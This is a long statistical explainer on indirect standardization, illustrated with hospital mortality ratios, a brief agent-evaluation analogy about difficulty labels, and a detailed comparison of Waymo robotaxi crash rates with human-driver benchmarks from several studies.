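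But Mid Staffordshire's later figures support the critics. The ratio was useful as a warning in 2007 but misleading afterwards as a measure of improvement. It fell steadily from a peak of 138 in early 2006, while the trust's crude death rate rose slightly until early 2008. Bottle and colleagues attribute the first part of the fall to a rise in expected deaths, which seems to have come partly from changes in recording. Its patients' average comorbidity score rose from 2.8 to 4.7 in two years, and Bottle and colleagues consider a real change in the patients unlikely. According to Straight Statistics' *The coding maze*, a 2009 hospital guide listed the trust among the most improved at about the time the regulator was calling it "appalling".

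It is also hard to know how many warnings are real. By chance alone, only 0.2% of average trusts would have ratios outside the plot's limits, but in 2008–09, 59 of 149 English hospital trusts did. Bottle and colleagues acknowledge that the plot cannot show whether the extra variation comes from differences in care or from other causes.

Mistakes about which patients to count can do more damage than mistakes about their risks. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* compared hospitals' administrative records with a detailed review of patients' charts. The records missed about half of the cases of a typical risk factor. With the correct set of sepsis patients, adjusted mortality based on the recorded risk factors still correlated at 0.91 with the results from the charts. The correlation fell to 0.09 when the records were also used to decide who had sepsis. For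 coding agents, the equivalent mistake would be to let each team decide which failed runs count as tasks.

Some hospital trusts in England, for example, currently record same-day emergency patients in a dataset that the mortality ratio doesn't use, so those patients are left out of the calculation. NHS England's *Reporting same day emergency care activity in the admitted patient care data* requires all trusts to record them in the same way by April 2027. NHS England expects only a small number of trusts to change band as a result, but says that a trust's ratio will typically take 12 months to become comparable after the trust changes how it records these patients.

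### When two teams label difficulty differently

Difficulty labels can distort comparisons between agents in the same way. Suppose two teams each give an agent the same 600 routine tasks and 400 hard ones, and both agents fail at the reference rates of 2% on routine tasks and 20% on hard ones. The first team labels its tasks correctly, but the second team's engineers are more experienced and label half of the hard tasks as routine.

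| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks labelled routine | 600 | 800 |
| Tasks labelled hard | 400 | 200 |
| Observed failures | 92 | 92 |
| Expected failures | 12 + 80 = 92 | 16 + 40 = 56 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.00 | 1.64 |

Both agents failed on 9.2% of their tasks, so the crude rates gave the right answer. Direct standardization would not avoid the error, because the second team's failure rate on "routine" tasks is also wrong. That rate is 6.5%, more than three times the reference rate, while the team's failure rate on "hard" tasks is the expected 20%.

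That pattern is a reason to check the labels, but an agent that really did badly on routine tasks would produce it too. The analyst can find out which explanation is right by having one person relabel a sample of both teams' tasks without knowing which team each came from.

Mohammed and colleagues suggest spotting risky variables by asking whether the recorded value would change if the same patient went to a different hospital. For agents, the analyst can ask whether a task's label would change if another team had received the task. A label that each team assigns by its own judgement fails this check, while one rater's estimate for all the teams passes. If managers judge teams by the ratio, teams also have a motive to label tasks as hard, since every such label raises the expected count.

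It helps to plot observed and expected failures separately over time. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) does this with deaths at a hospital trust whose standardised mortality ratio had risen from 99 to 118. If an agent's ratio falls because its expected count has risen, the analyst should check whether the agent's tasks have become harder or have only been labeled as harder.

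## How robotaxi crash rates are matched to human ones

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, in effect uses indirect standardization to compare its cars with human drivers. The strata are small geographic areas, and the expected count is the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles in those areas.

### Counting the same thing on both sides

The comparison starts from human benchmarks for whole counties, which Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published in 2024. They divided the number of vehicles in police crash reports by official estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where Waymo operates. A single national rate would be a poor substitute because human crash rates vary widely by location. Waymo's Safety Impact hub lists human benchmarks of 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco.

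Both the crashes and the miles cover only passenger vehicles on surface streets, which here means all roads except freeways. Waymo's cars are passenger vehicles, and they have driven relatively few driverless miles on freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues) now provides freeway benchmarks, but the hub's comparison still leaves freeways out.

A crash rate can count either crashes or crashed vehicles, and counting vehicles nearly doubles the human rate. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. A taxi company with one crash in 100 miles is doing as well as they are, but would look twice as bad compared with a rate of one in 200. In 2022, American police reported 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles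 per million miles. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers, as do all the crash rates below.

Waymo leaves out incidents in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, because police data would not count the car as a crashed vehicle in either case.

The hub's main outcomes are crashes with any injury, crashes in which an airbag deployed, and crashes with a serious injury or a death. An injury to anyone involved counts, including pedestrians and people in other cars, regardless of who was at fault. For injury crashes, Waymo also multiplies the human rate by about 1.47 (our calculation) to account for the 32% that nobody reports to the police.

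*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, an early version of the comparison by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.14 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel. Waymo had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85% below the human benchmark of 2.80. The benchmark was matched to the counties where Waymo drove but not to locations within them, so the comparison relied on the assumption that Waymo's taxis and human drivers spread their driving across each county in the same way.

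### Reweighting the county by Waymo's miles

They don't. Waymo's taxis go where passengers want to go, so they do more of their driving in commercial districts and on routes between dense areas, and less of it in residential ones. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, corrected for this by dividing each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres. If Waymo drove *n*ⱼ miles in cell *j*, and human drivers crash there at a rate of *q*ⱼ, the reweighted benchmark is

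Σ *n*ⱼ × *q*ⱼ / Σ *n*ⱼ

The top line is the expected count. Dividing it by Waymo's total miles gives the human rate directly standardized to the mix of places where Waymo drives. Chen and colleagues call the result a "dynamic" benchmark because it changes with that mix.

In a hypothetical county, human drivers crash 9 times per million miles downtown and 3 times per million in the suburbs. They do 20% of their driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, so the county rate is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2. A robotaxi company that does 60% of its driving downtown should be compared with the human rate for that mix, which is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6. If the company's own rate is 3, it has 29% fewer crashes per mile than the county average but 55% fewer than human drivers would have had on its routes.

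To estimate the human crash rate in each cell, Chen and colleagues mapped the police-reported crashes from 2022. They estimated the miles driven by multiplying the average daily traffic on each stretch of road by its length, then scaled the total to match official mileage for passenger vehicles. Only about 0.01% of Waymo's miles were in cells without any recorded human mileage.

The mileage in these rates is less reliable than the crash counts because the traffic data represent local roads poorly. In a cell with many small streets, the recorded mileage may be too low and the crash rate therefore too high. Waymo drives less in residential areas than people do, so this error would, if anything, make its reweighted benchmark too low. Chen and colleagues chose fairly large cells because police reports do not always give a crash's exact location. Large cells can hide differences between neighbouring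 streets, which tends to move the reweighted benchmark closer to the county average.

The table shows the reweighted benchmark divided by the unadjusted one, with 90% intervals, for 21.9 million Waymo miles up to June 2024.

| City | Police-reported crash | Any injury | Airbag deployed | Serious injury or death | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 1.38 (1.35–1.41) | 1.38 (1.34–1.42) | 1.32 (1.25–1.40) | 1.47 (1.32–1.65) | 1.10 (0.88–1.34) |
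| Phoenix | 1.14 (1.13–1.16) | 1.19 (1.16–1.22) | 1.12 (1.09–1.14) | 1.20 (1.11–1.28) | 1.16 (1.00–1.34) |
| Los Angeles | 1.21 (1.18–1.24) | 1.34 (1.30–1.37) | 1.24 (1.18–1.30) | 0.99 (0.91–1.07) | 0.93 (0.72–1.15) |

In San Francisco, reweighting raised the human rate of police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. The rate in Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix, rose only from 4.31 to 4.91. Fatal crashes were too few to show clearly whether Waymo drives in deadlier places than human drivers do. The uncertainty intervals account for chance in the number of crashes but not for errors in the mileage, so they are probably too narrow.

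The ratio also changed as Waymo expanded. Most of its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were in and around the Sunset, a neighbourhood where people crash less often than in the rest of the city, so the ratio there began below 1. It rose above 1 as the taxis moved into the busier north-east. Waymo's first driverless fleet in Arizona operated only in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and had a ratio of 1.01. The fleet that replaced it also covers downtown Phoenix and has a ratio of 1.14. A fixed county benchmark would have made Waymo's early record in San Francisco look too good, then made its driving seem to get worse as it moved onto streets where people crash more often.

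All five researchers behind this method work for Waymo, and the adjustment mostly favours the company. But the method is ordinary standardization, and Waymo publishes the crashes and miles for each cell, so others can repeat the calculation with different cells. The hub's benchmark adjusts only for location. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, extends the comparison to account for when people drive.

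### From 57 million miles to 271 million

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied the reweighted benchmark to 56.7 million driverless miles and divided the crashes into eleven types, such as collisions at intersections and collisions with cyclists.

Breaking crashes down by type shows where the difference between Waymo and human drivers arises, but it doesn't adjust for anything further. Crash types aren't strata, because a car's miles can't be divided among them, so every type has the same exposure. On the hub, which now covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026, nearly half of the difference in injury crashes comes from intersections, where people would have had 404 such crashes over Waymo's miles and Waymo had 15. For front-to-rear collisions, where one vehicle runs into the back of another, the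 expected count was 169 and Waymo had 88, a reduction of only 48%.

The total for injury crashes can be calculated from the hub's figures for each city. In the table, the expected count is Waymo's miles times the reweighted human rate. Waymo rounds the rates it publishes, but only one whole number of crashes fits each city's rate, so the observed counts are exact.

| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Human rate per million | Expected crashes | Observed crashes | Reduction |
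|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 180 | 52 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 6.71 | 553 | 55 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 167 | 58 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 68 | 11 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 56 | 7 | 87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Waymo had 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected, for an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.18. The difference of 841 crashes matches the number on the hub. By Liddell's exact limits, the reduction is between 79% and 85% (our calculation).

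Reweighting by location accounts for some of this reduction, but not most of it. Dividing the expected counts for Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles by Chen and colleagues' ratios for injury crashes gives a rough estimate of the counts under unadjusted county rates. The three cities' combined expected count falls from 900 to 676, and their reduction falls from 82% to 76%. This estimate assumes that the 2024 ratios still hold, although Waymo has driven far more miles since then.

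Waymo reports a 95% reduction in serious injuries and deaths, based on only three crashes where about 58 were expected. We calculate that the same type of interval for this reduction runs from 85% to 99%. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison.

Waymo's reported rate of airbag crashes has fallen by about half. An explanatory note on the hub uses an earlier total of 34 crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The current total is 80, so Waymo had 46 in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million (our calculation). The human benchmark hardly changed, from 1.65 to 1.61 per million miles, so a shift toward places where people have fewer airbag crashes doesn't explain the improvement. Unless Waymo changed how it counts these crashes, its cars have probably become safer or their driving conditions have become easier in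 ways that location doesn't capture.

### How much the total depends on San Francisco

San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of its expected injury crashes. It therefore has more than half the weight in the overall reduction, and its own reduction is the largest of the five cities. The reductions vary too much between cities for chance to explain. The exact confidence interval for the reduction is 87% to 93% in San Francisco and 55% to 74% in Los Angeles (our calculations).

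Other ways of combining the cities give a smaller reduction.

| How the cities are combined | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|
| Each city weighted by its expected crashes, as on the hub | 82% |
| Each city weighted equally | 80% |
| Each city weighted by Waymo's miles | 77% |
| Four cities, on the mix of miles that people drive | 75% |
| San Francisco left out | 73% |

The fourth figure uses 2024 human mileage from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which covers four areas and excludes Atlanta. The Los Angeles area accounted for 54% of those miles and the San Francisco area for 12%. On that mix, Waymo's directly standardized rate would be 0.73 injury crashes per million miles and the human rate would be 2.97. This assumes that both rates would hold outside the parts of each area where Waymo now drives.

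The right figure depends on the question. The 82% reduction compares Waymo's injury crashes with those people would have had on the miles Waymo actually drove. An estimate of what would happen if robotaxis took over an equal share of driving in each area would give more weight to Los Angeles. The hub's figure will also change as Waymo grows. Doubling its miles in Los Angeles, with crash rates in every city unchanged, would lower the overall reduction from 82% to 80%.

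Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers varies by city mainly because the human benchmarks vary. Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark in San Francisco is 3.4 times the one in Phoenix. Waymo therefore shows a far larger reduction in San Francisco than in Phoenix, even though its injury crash rate is slightly higher in San Francisco.

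The estimate for airbag crashes depends much less on one city. San Francisco's benchmark for these crashes is only 1.5 times Phoenix's, and San Francisco accounts for 36% of the expected crashes rather than 54%. All five ways of combining the cities give 80% to 84% fewer airbag crashes for Waymo than for human drivers (our calculations).

San Francisco may have so many injuries for its number of airbag crashes because more of its crashes involve pedestrians and cyclists, who can be hurt without an airbag going off. Police there might also record minor injuries more readily. That cannot fully explain the difference, since the city's benchmark for serious injuries and deaths is nearly four times Phoenix's. Waymo's published rates do not show how much each factor contributes.

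### A different method from the insurance institute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American road-safety research body, supported the study by Teoh and colleagues, which is still a preprint. The study doesn't use Waymo's benchmarks, but it relies on Waymo for mileage data. Two of its three researchers have worked with Waymo staff on a checklist for studies of this kind.

Teoh and colleagues started from the crash reports that companies must send to the federal regulator, covering July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents involving several companies' automated vehicles. They kept 736 after excluding incidents that were not on public roads, were not crashes, or happened while a person was driving, along with two that had no usable description.

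Many of the incidents were minor bumps that a human driver would never have reported. Teoh and colleagues read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, instead of raising the human rate to allow for unreported crashes. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

The human rate comes from police-reported crashes and federal mileage estimates for the urbanized area around each city, a built-up region defined by the Census Bureau. Like Waymo's rate, it excludes freeways and counts crashed vehicles. The human data are not limited to passenger vehicles, which account for over 90% of urban driving, and the areas are not reweighted by where Waymo drives.

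| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate | Human rate | Difference, all crashes | Difference, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −82% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −78% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% | no Waymo crashes |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | −81% |

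The rates are per million miles. We calculated the differences for injury crashes in each area from the study's counts. The Austin result is based on two crashes and is compatible with anything from a large reduction to a severalfold increase.

The 68% reduction depends heavily on the "maybe" cases, which make up 39 of the 64 crashes. Teoh and colleagues included them to avoid overstating Waymo's safety. If we count only the 25 crashes they were confident a person would have reported, the reduction is 88% (our calculation).

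The breakdown by type also explains why Waymo does less well on front-to-rear collisions. Of the 15 such crashes that involved only two vehicles, another driver hit the Waymo car in 13. Waymo's rate of running into other vehicles was 91% below the human rate, while its rate of being hit from behind was only 40% lower, and that 40% difference could be due to chance.

### Does the overall figure match the cities?

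The overall human rate of 4.06 is all the human crashes in the four areas, 901,525, divided by all the human miles, 222 billion. It therefore weights each area by its share of human miles, while Waymo's rate of 1.28 weights each area by its share of Waymo's miles. San Francisco accounts for 32% of Waymo's miles but 12% of human miles, and Los Angeles accounts for 10% of Waymo's miles but 41% of human miles.

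Indirect standardization removes this mismatch. At the human rates in the table, Waymo's miles would have produced 131 crashes in Phoenix, 38 in San Francisco, 21 in Los Angeles and 2 in Austin, or 192 in total. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer (our calculation). Correcting for the mix of cities hardly changes the result, because the pooled human rate is too high a benchmark for San Francisco and too low for Phoenix, and these errors nearly cancel out.

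Matching by year as well as by city gives 206 expected crashes and a reduction of 69%, but the yearly rates may be less reliable than rates for the whole period. Between 2023 and 2024, the recorded human mileage in the San Francisco area rose by 29% while the number of crashes fell by 4%. In Phoenix, the mileage fell by 18% while crashes hardly changed. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how the states report mileage. The 67% estimate uses each area's rate for the whole period, which reduces the effect of a single bad year.

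The problem matters more for San Francisco alone, where Waymo drove 84% of its miles in 2024. Matching by year lowers the estimated reduction there from 35% to 27%, while assuming that the 2023 human rate still held in 2024 raises it to 43%. Even if the mileage is right, 25 crashes against an expected 38 are compatible with a reduction anywhere from 4% to 58% (our calculations).

### Why San Francisco looks so different

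San Francisco is Waymo's best city for injury crashes on the company's own hub, but it is also where the IIHS study found the smallest clear advantage. The reductions usually quoted are Waymo's 90%, which covers injury crashes, and the IIHS's 35%, which covers all crashes that a person would have reported, including those with only property damage. For injury crashes in San Francisco, the IIHS data show a 76% reduction, so the difference in outcomes accounts for most of the gap.

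That 76% is based on only five Waymo crashes, compared with about 21 expected. We calculate an interval of 43% to 92% for it, so the two studies' results for injuries in San Francisco are statistically compatible.

Waymo has no advantage in the IIHS data for San Francisco when injury crashes are excluded. It had 1.25 crashes per million miles with no recorded injury, compared with 1.12 for human drivers (our calculation). The human figure is probably too low because, as Chen and colleagues note, some police agencies in California report only part of their non-injury crashes and others report none. Injury crashes make up 53% of the human crashes in the San Francisco data but only 29% in the Phoenix data, as expected if many minor crashes in San Francisco were missing.

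The other large difference is the area covered. During the study, Waymo's driverless service in San Francisco was roughly limited to the county, the dense northern end of a peninsula. The urbanized area used for comparison also includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and consider the wider region a reasonable comparison, but do not measure how the mismatch affects the result.

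Chen and colleagues' rates suggest that the effect is large. The table below compares Waymo's rate of 1.56 from the IIHS study with three human rates for police-reported crashes.

| Human rate for San Francisco | Crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Urbanized area, from the IIHS study | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| County, from Chen and colleagues | 5.86 | 73% lower |
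| County, reweighted by Waymo's miles | 8.08 | 81% lower |

Most of the change comes from replacing the urbanized area with the county, and reweighting within the county adds a smaller amount. The percentages are approximate because they combine two studies that classified roads and vehicles slightly differently. A difference in years does not explain the change, since the IIHS rate for 2022 alone, the year of Chen and colleagues' crash data, is 2.55.

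The Phoenix rates support this interpretation. Before any reweighting, the two studies' human rates there are close, at 4.63 for the urbanized area and 4.31 for the county. A general difference in method that raised Waymo's benchmarks should have raised the Phoenix benchmark too. The rates differ sharply only in San Francisco, where the county is a small and unusually dense part of the urbanized area.

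This is still an inference, because neither study calculated both a county rate and an urbanized-area rate with the same data and rules. Part of the gap could come from how the studies located crashes. Many Californian records lacked coordinates. Teoh and colleagues placed those crashes by matching city and region names to a map, while Chen and colleagues looked up the streets. If the name matching missed crashes in the urbanized area, the human rate would be lower, because the area's miles would still be counted. The jump in San Francisco's recorded mileage would also lower the human rate for 2024.

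For injury crashes, the hub's human rate in San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles, about 5.2 times the IIHS rate of 1.28. The correction for unreported injuries accounts for a factor of about 1.47, and the reweighting for about 1.38 if Chen and colleagues' ratio still applies. That leaves a factor of about 2.6, close to the 2.4 between the county and the urbanized area for all police-reported crashes. In Phoenix, the same calculation leaves a factor of about 0.8.

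Waymo's own injury crash rate in San Francisco also differs between the studies. It is 0.67 per million miles in the hub and 0.31 in the IIHS study, partly because the hub includes every alleged injury, while Teoh and colleagues usually excluded a crash if someone complained of pain but left the scene. The wider definition raises Waymo's rate, which offsets some of the effect of the hub's higher human benchmark.

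A county rate is the better match for a service that stays within the county, and the reweighted rate is better still if the cell data are sound. The 35% is therefore probably too low as a comparison between Waymo and people driving the same streets in San Francisco. Recalculating the IIHS human rate for the county alone, with the study's own rules for crashes and roads, would show how much too low it is. Teoh and colleagues decided against this because splitting the mileage by county while leaving out freeways would take a lot of time and require further assumptions.

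## What the matched robotaxi comparisons leave unadjusted

Waymo matches its human benchmark to the places where its cars drive, but not to the time of day, the weather or the number of people on board. Robotaxi companies also report crashes under different rules than human drivers do. The average human driver may not be the right comparison either.

Any of these differences would have to be very large to explain the whole result. Waymo had 183 injury crashes against the 1,024 expected from the benchmark, which would have to be 5.6 times too high for the advantage to disappear. In the IIHS study, which includes less serious crashes, the benchmark would have to be 3 times too high (our calculations). Smaller errors could still change the size of the reduction.

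### Time of day

The mileage data behind the benchmark are annual averages, so Waymo cannot split them by hour. Waymo cites Chen and colleagues' finding that people crash more often per mile late at night than during the day. If robotaxis do a larger share of their driving late at night than people do, the benchmark is too low and Waymo's real advantage is larger than published.

Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, expected the opposite bias. They note that driverless cars in San Francisco had limited daytime service and drove more at night, when there were fewer road users and traffic was easier. Both arguments can be right, because late-night streets are emptier but more of the people driving on them are likely to be drunk or tired. A benchmark for all drivers at those hours would be higher than the daytime one, while a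 benchmark for sober drivers might be lower.

In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. Teoh and colleagues warn that these shares don't show who is more likely to crash at night, since nobody publishes the miles driven in the dark. If Waymo and human drivers did the same share of their driving in the dark, Waymo's crash rate would be 52% lower than the human rate in the dark and 74% lower in daylight. But if people do 25% of their driving in the dark and Waymo does 38%, as a taxi service easily could, the reduction is the same in the dark and in daylight (our calculations).

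Suppose, for illustration, that people crash three times as often per mile late at night as at other times, and that they do 5% of their driving then while Waymo does 20%. Adjusting for time of day would raise the benchmark by 27%, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would go from 82% to 86%.

### Weather and fast roads

Snow is rare in the cities where Waymo operates, so it hardly affects either side of the comparison and does not bias it. For the same reason, the results provide little evidence about how the cars would do in a snowy city.

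If Waymo's cars stayed off the road in storms while people kept driving, the comparison in the IIHS study could favour Waymo, but only slightly. Only 5% of the human crashes were on wet roads, so even if Waymo had never driven on one, removing those crashes would lower the human rate by no more than 5%. Waymo's cars do drive on wet roads, since two of their 64 crashes happened there.

Freeways account for a larger share of human crashes, about 22% in the same areas. Both studies leave freeways out, which does not distort the comparison on other roads, but readers can't extend the result to freeways, where the overlap condition fails.

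The remaining roads still differ in speed limit. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data were on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. At least 20% of the human crashes were on roads with limits above 45 mph, where Waymo had none. If Waymo never used those faster roads, a fair benchmark would leave them out. Removing the human crashes on those roads but keeping the human miles driven there overcorrects, and lowers Waymo's reduction from 68% to 61%. If we also divide the crashes with no recorded speed limit in the same proportions as the others, the reduction falls to 58% (our calculations).

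The hub's reweighting by location should capture part of this difference, since areas with fast roads get little weight if Waymo seldom drives there.

### Minor contacts

Early comparisons made automated cars look dangerous. In *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (2017), Favarò and colleagues calculated that automated test cars drove 42,017 miles per crash and conventional cars about 500,000. That is about 24 crashes per million miles for automated cars and 2 for conventional cars.

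California required self-driving car companies to report property damage of any amount, while human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if the damage reaches $1,000, and many don't report even the crashes they should. We therefore can't tell from the early figures how much of the twelvefold gap was due to differences in reporting rather than driving.

Companies still report many trivial contacts. Waymo estimates that in 41% of the crashes it reports to the federal regulator, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. This problem is central to the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, which recommends how to compare the crash rates of automated cars and human drivers. Researchers from Waymo and the IIHS helped write it. The checklist also advises reporting crashes per mile rather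 than miles per crash, because equal gains in miles per crash can mean very different reductions in crashes.

Waymo corrects for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. Without this correction, the expected count would fall from 1,024 to about 697, and the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 74% (our calculation). The 32% is a national estimate with no confidence interval, and Waymo acknowledges that the true figure may differ between cities.

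The same remedy is much less reliable for crashes that only damage property. Waymo puts the share of these that people don't report at 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. Adjusting for the first figure would multiply the human rate by 2.5, and adjusting for the second would multiply it by 3.3. The crashes people don't report may also not resemble the minor contacts that companies must report.

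Another remedy is to count only crashes that are hard to overlook, such as those with a serious injury or an airbag deployment. Waymo does not correct for unreported crashes in these categories. People probably fail to report some of them too, which would make the benchmark too low and Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is. But there are few such crashes, and only three of Waymo's involved a serious injury or death.

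Companies tow robotaxis that can no longer drive themselves, even if the damage is slight, so a tow doesn't always indicate a serious crash. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) analysed federal reports from all the companies that operate automated cars. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, and in 159 the other vehicle was. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, sideswipes between vehicles going the same way made up 2.2 times as large a share of automated crashes as of human ones. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, the ratio fell to 0.34.

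Teoh and colleagues avoided both the correction and the small numbers by reading the incident descriptions to judge whether each crash was reportable. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each judgement. As a check, they looked for any mention of the police in the federal record, for instance as a source or an investigator, and found one for 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

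Teoh and colleagues take this as a sign that their method overstates how many of these crashes reached the police, but their figures suggest that it understates the number. Because the "no" group is so large, we calculate that the three percentages imply a total of about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted as reportable. This does not prove that 159 is too low, since police may turn up at a minor robotaxi crash that they would have ignored between two ordinary cars.

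Jang used a language model to apply similar rules, and it classified 26.8% of the incidents as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for the three researchers on nearly the same set. If Waymo's count were too low by the same proportion, its reduction would be 61% instead of 68% (our calculation).

The companies write these descriptions and sometimes leave out important facts. Jang found that the model rejected 18% of crashes with an airbag deployment because the description never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues guarded against this by using the separate record of airbag deployments. They don't think reading every description will remain practical as fleets grow. Since June 2025 the federal rule has set a minimum level of property damage, which removes many trivial contacts but doesn't account for crashes that people fail to report.

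### Empty cars

A human-driven car always carries at least one person who could be hurt, while a robotaxi on its way to a passenger is empty. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Six of those 31 involved an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people on board.

Jang estimates that occupancy explains about 42% of the difference in severity between automated and human crashes. Someone was injured in 66% of the human crashes and 28% of the 167 driverless ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. When the driverless car had a passenger, someone was injured in 44% of crashes, which narrows the gap to 21.8 points.

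Jang's figures measure how often a crash injures someone, not how often the cars crash, so the 42% does not mean that Waymo's safety advantage shrinks by 42%. If every Waymo crash had been as likely to cause an injury as those with passengers on board, there would be about 285 injury crashes on the hub instead of 183, based on Jang's figures, and the reduction would be 72% instead of 82%. Using the IIHS figures, it would be 75% (our calculations).

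Both estimates are rough because they rest on small samples, and Jang's also includes other companies. Cars with passengers may also take different routes, at different times and speeds, than empty cars heading to a pickup, so any difference between them may not be due to occupancy alone.

Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag crashes are also 82% below the human benchmark. This is good evidence that empty cars do not explain most of the advantage. It can't show how much empty cars contribute to the injury figure, because airbag crashes and injury crashes are different sets and could have fallen by different amounts for other reasons.

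Collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are a better test, because the person hurt is usually outside the car. By the hub's figures, Waymo had 24 such injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 201, a reduction of 88% (our calculation). Empty seats can explain very little of this reduction.

Whether to adjust for occupancy depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how well the software drives should adjust for it. For a city interested in total injuries, having fewer people at risk is a real benefit, although Teoh and colleagues point out that extra traffic from robotaxis could reduce or reverse it.

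Whether robotaxis cause a net increase in crashes depends on how many miles they drive for each human mile they replace, so Waymo uses the wrong threshold when it answers that it would have to increase total mileage by more than 80%. At the hub's rates, injury crashes would rise only if robotaxis drove more than 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced (our calculation). But a robotaxi trip that replaces a walk replaces no driving, so it adds some crash risk however safe the car is.

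### Which human drivers

The choice of human drivers changes the question that the comparison answers.

| Human drivers | Question |
|---|---|
| All drivers in the area | Would there be fewer crashes if robotaxis replaced average driving? |
| People in newer cars | Is the advantage more than that of a modern vehicle? |
| Ride-hail drivers | Would passengers be safer than in an Uber? |
| Sober, attentive drivers | Does the system drive as well as a person should? |

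The hub compares Waymo with all drivers. Waymo says this comparison is the usual starting point for a new safety technology, and that the crash and mileage data needed for it are public.

The main evidence on newer cars comes from insurance claims. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) describes an analysis with the reinsurer Swiss Re of liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. By our calculation, the newer cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car, so vehicle age explains little of Waymo's advantage.

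Claims also don't depend on what people tell the police. But they are a rough measure of fault, so a crash in which another driver hits a robotaxi from behind would usually not count. The 92% for injury claims is therefore not comparable with the hub's 82%.

Chen and Shladover objected to an earlier Swiss Re study because insurers know how many cars they cover but have to estimate how far people drive them. The study also combined data from San Francisco and Phoenix. Chen and Shladover instead compared robotaxis with Uber drivers, using only trips in San Francisco and excluding freeways.

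| San Francisco | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139,048,544 | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Waymo, driverless tests, 2022–23 | 994,842 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless tests, 2022–23 | 461,045 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, paid driverless rides, 2022–23 | 266,021 | 17 | 63.9 |

Waymo's crash rate was too uncertain to show whether its robotaxis or Uber's drivers were safer. With 14 crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 24 per million miles (our calculation). The comparison was probably also unfair to the robotaxis, because their operators had to report every contact, while Uber's drivers may not have told the company about all of theirs. Two university studies of leased ride-hail cars in the city had estimated much higher rates for human drivers, at 36 and 51 crashes per million miles. Chen and Shladover suspect that those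 estimates are too high, partly because the researchers may have counted some crashes twice.

Waymo and Cruise drove in the same city under the same federal reporting rules, but Cruise's crash rate was more than four times Waymo's. Waymo's record is therefore not evidence about robotaxis in general. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, and the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

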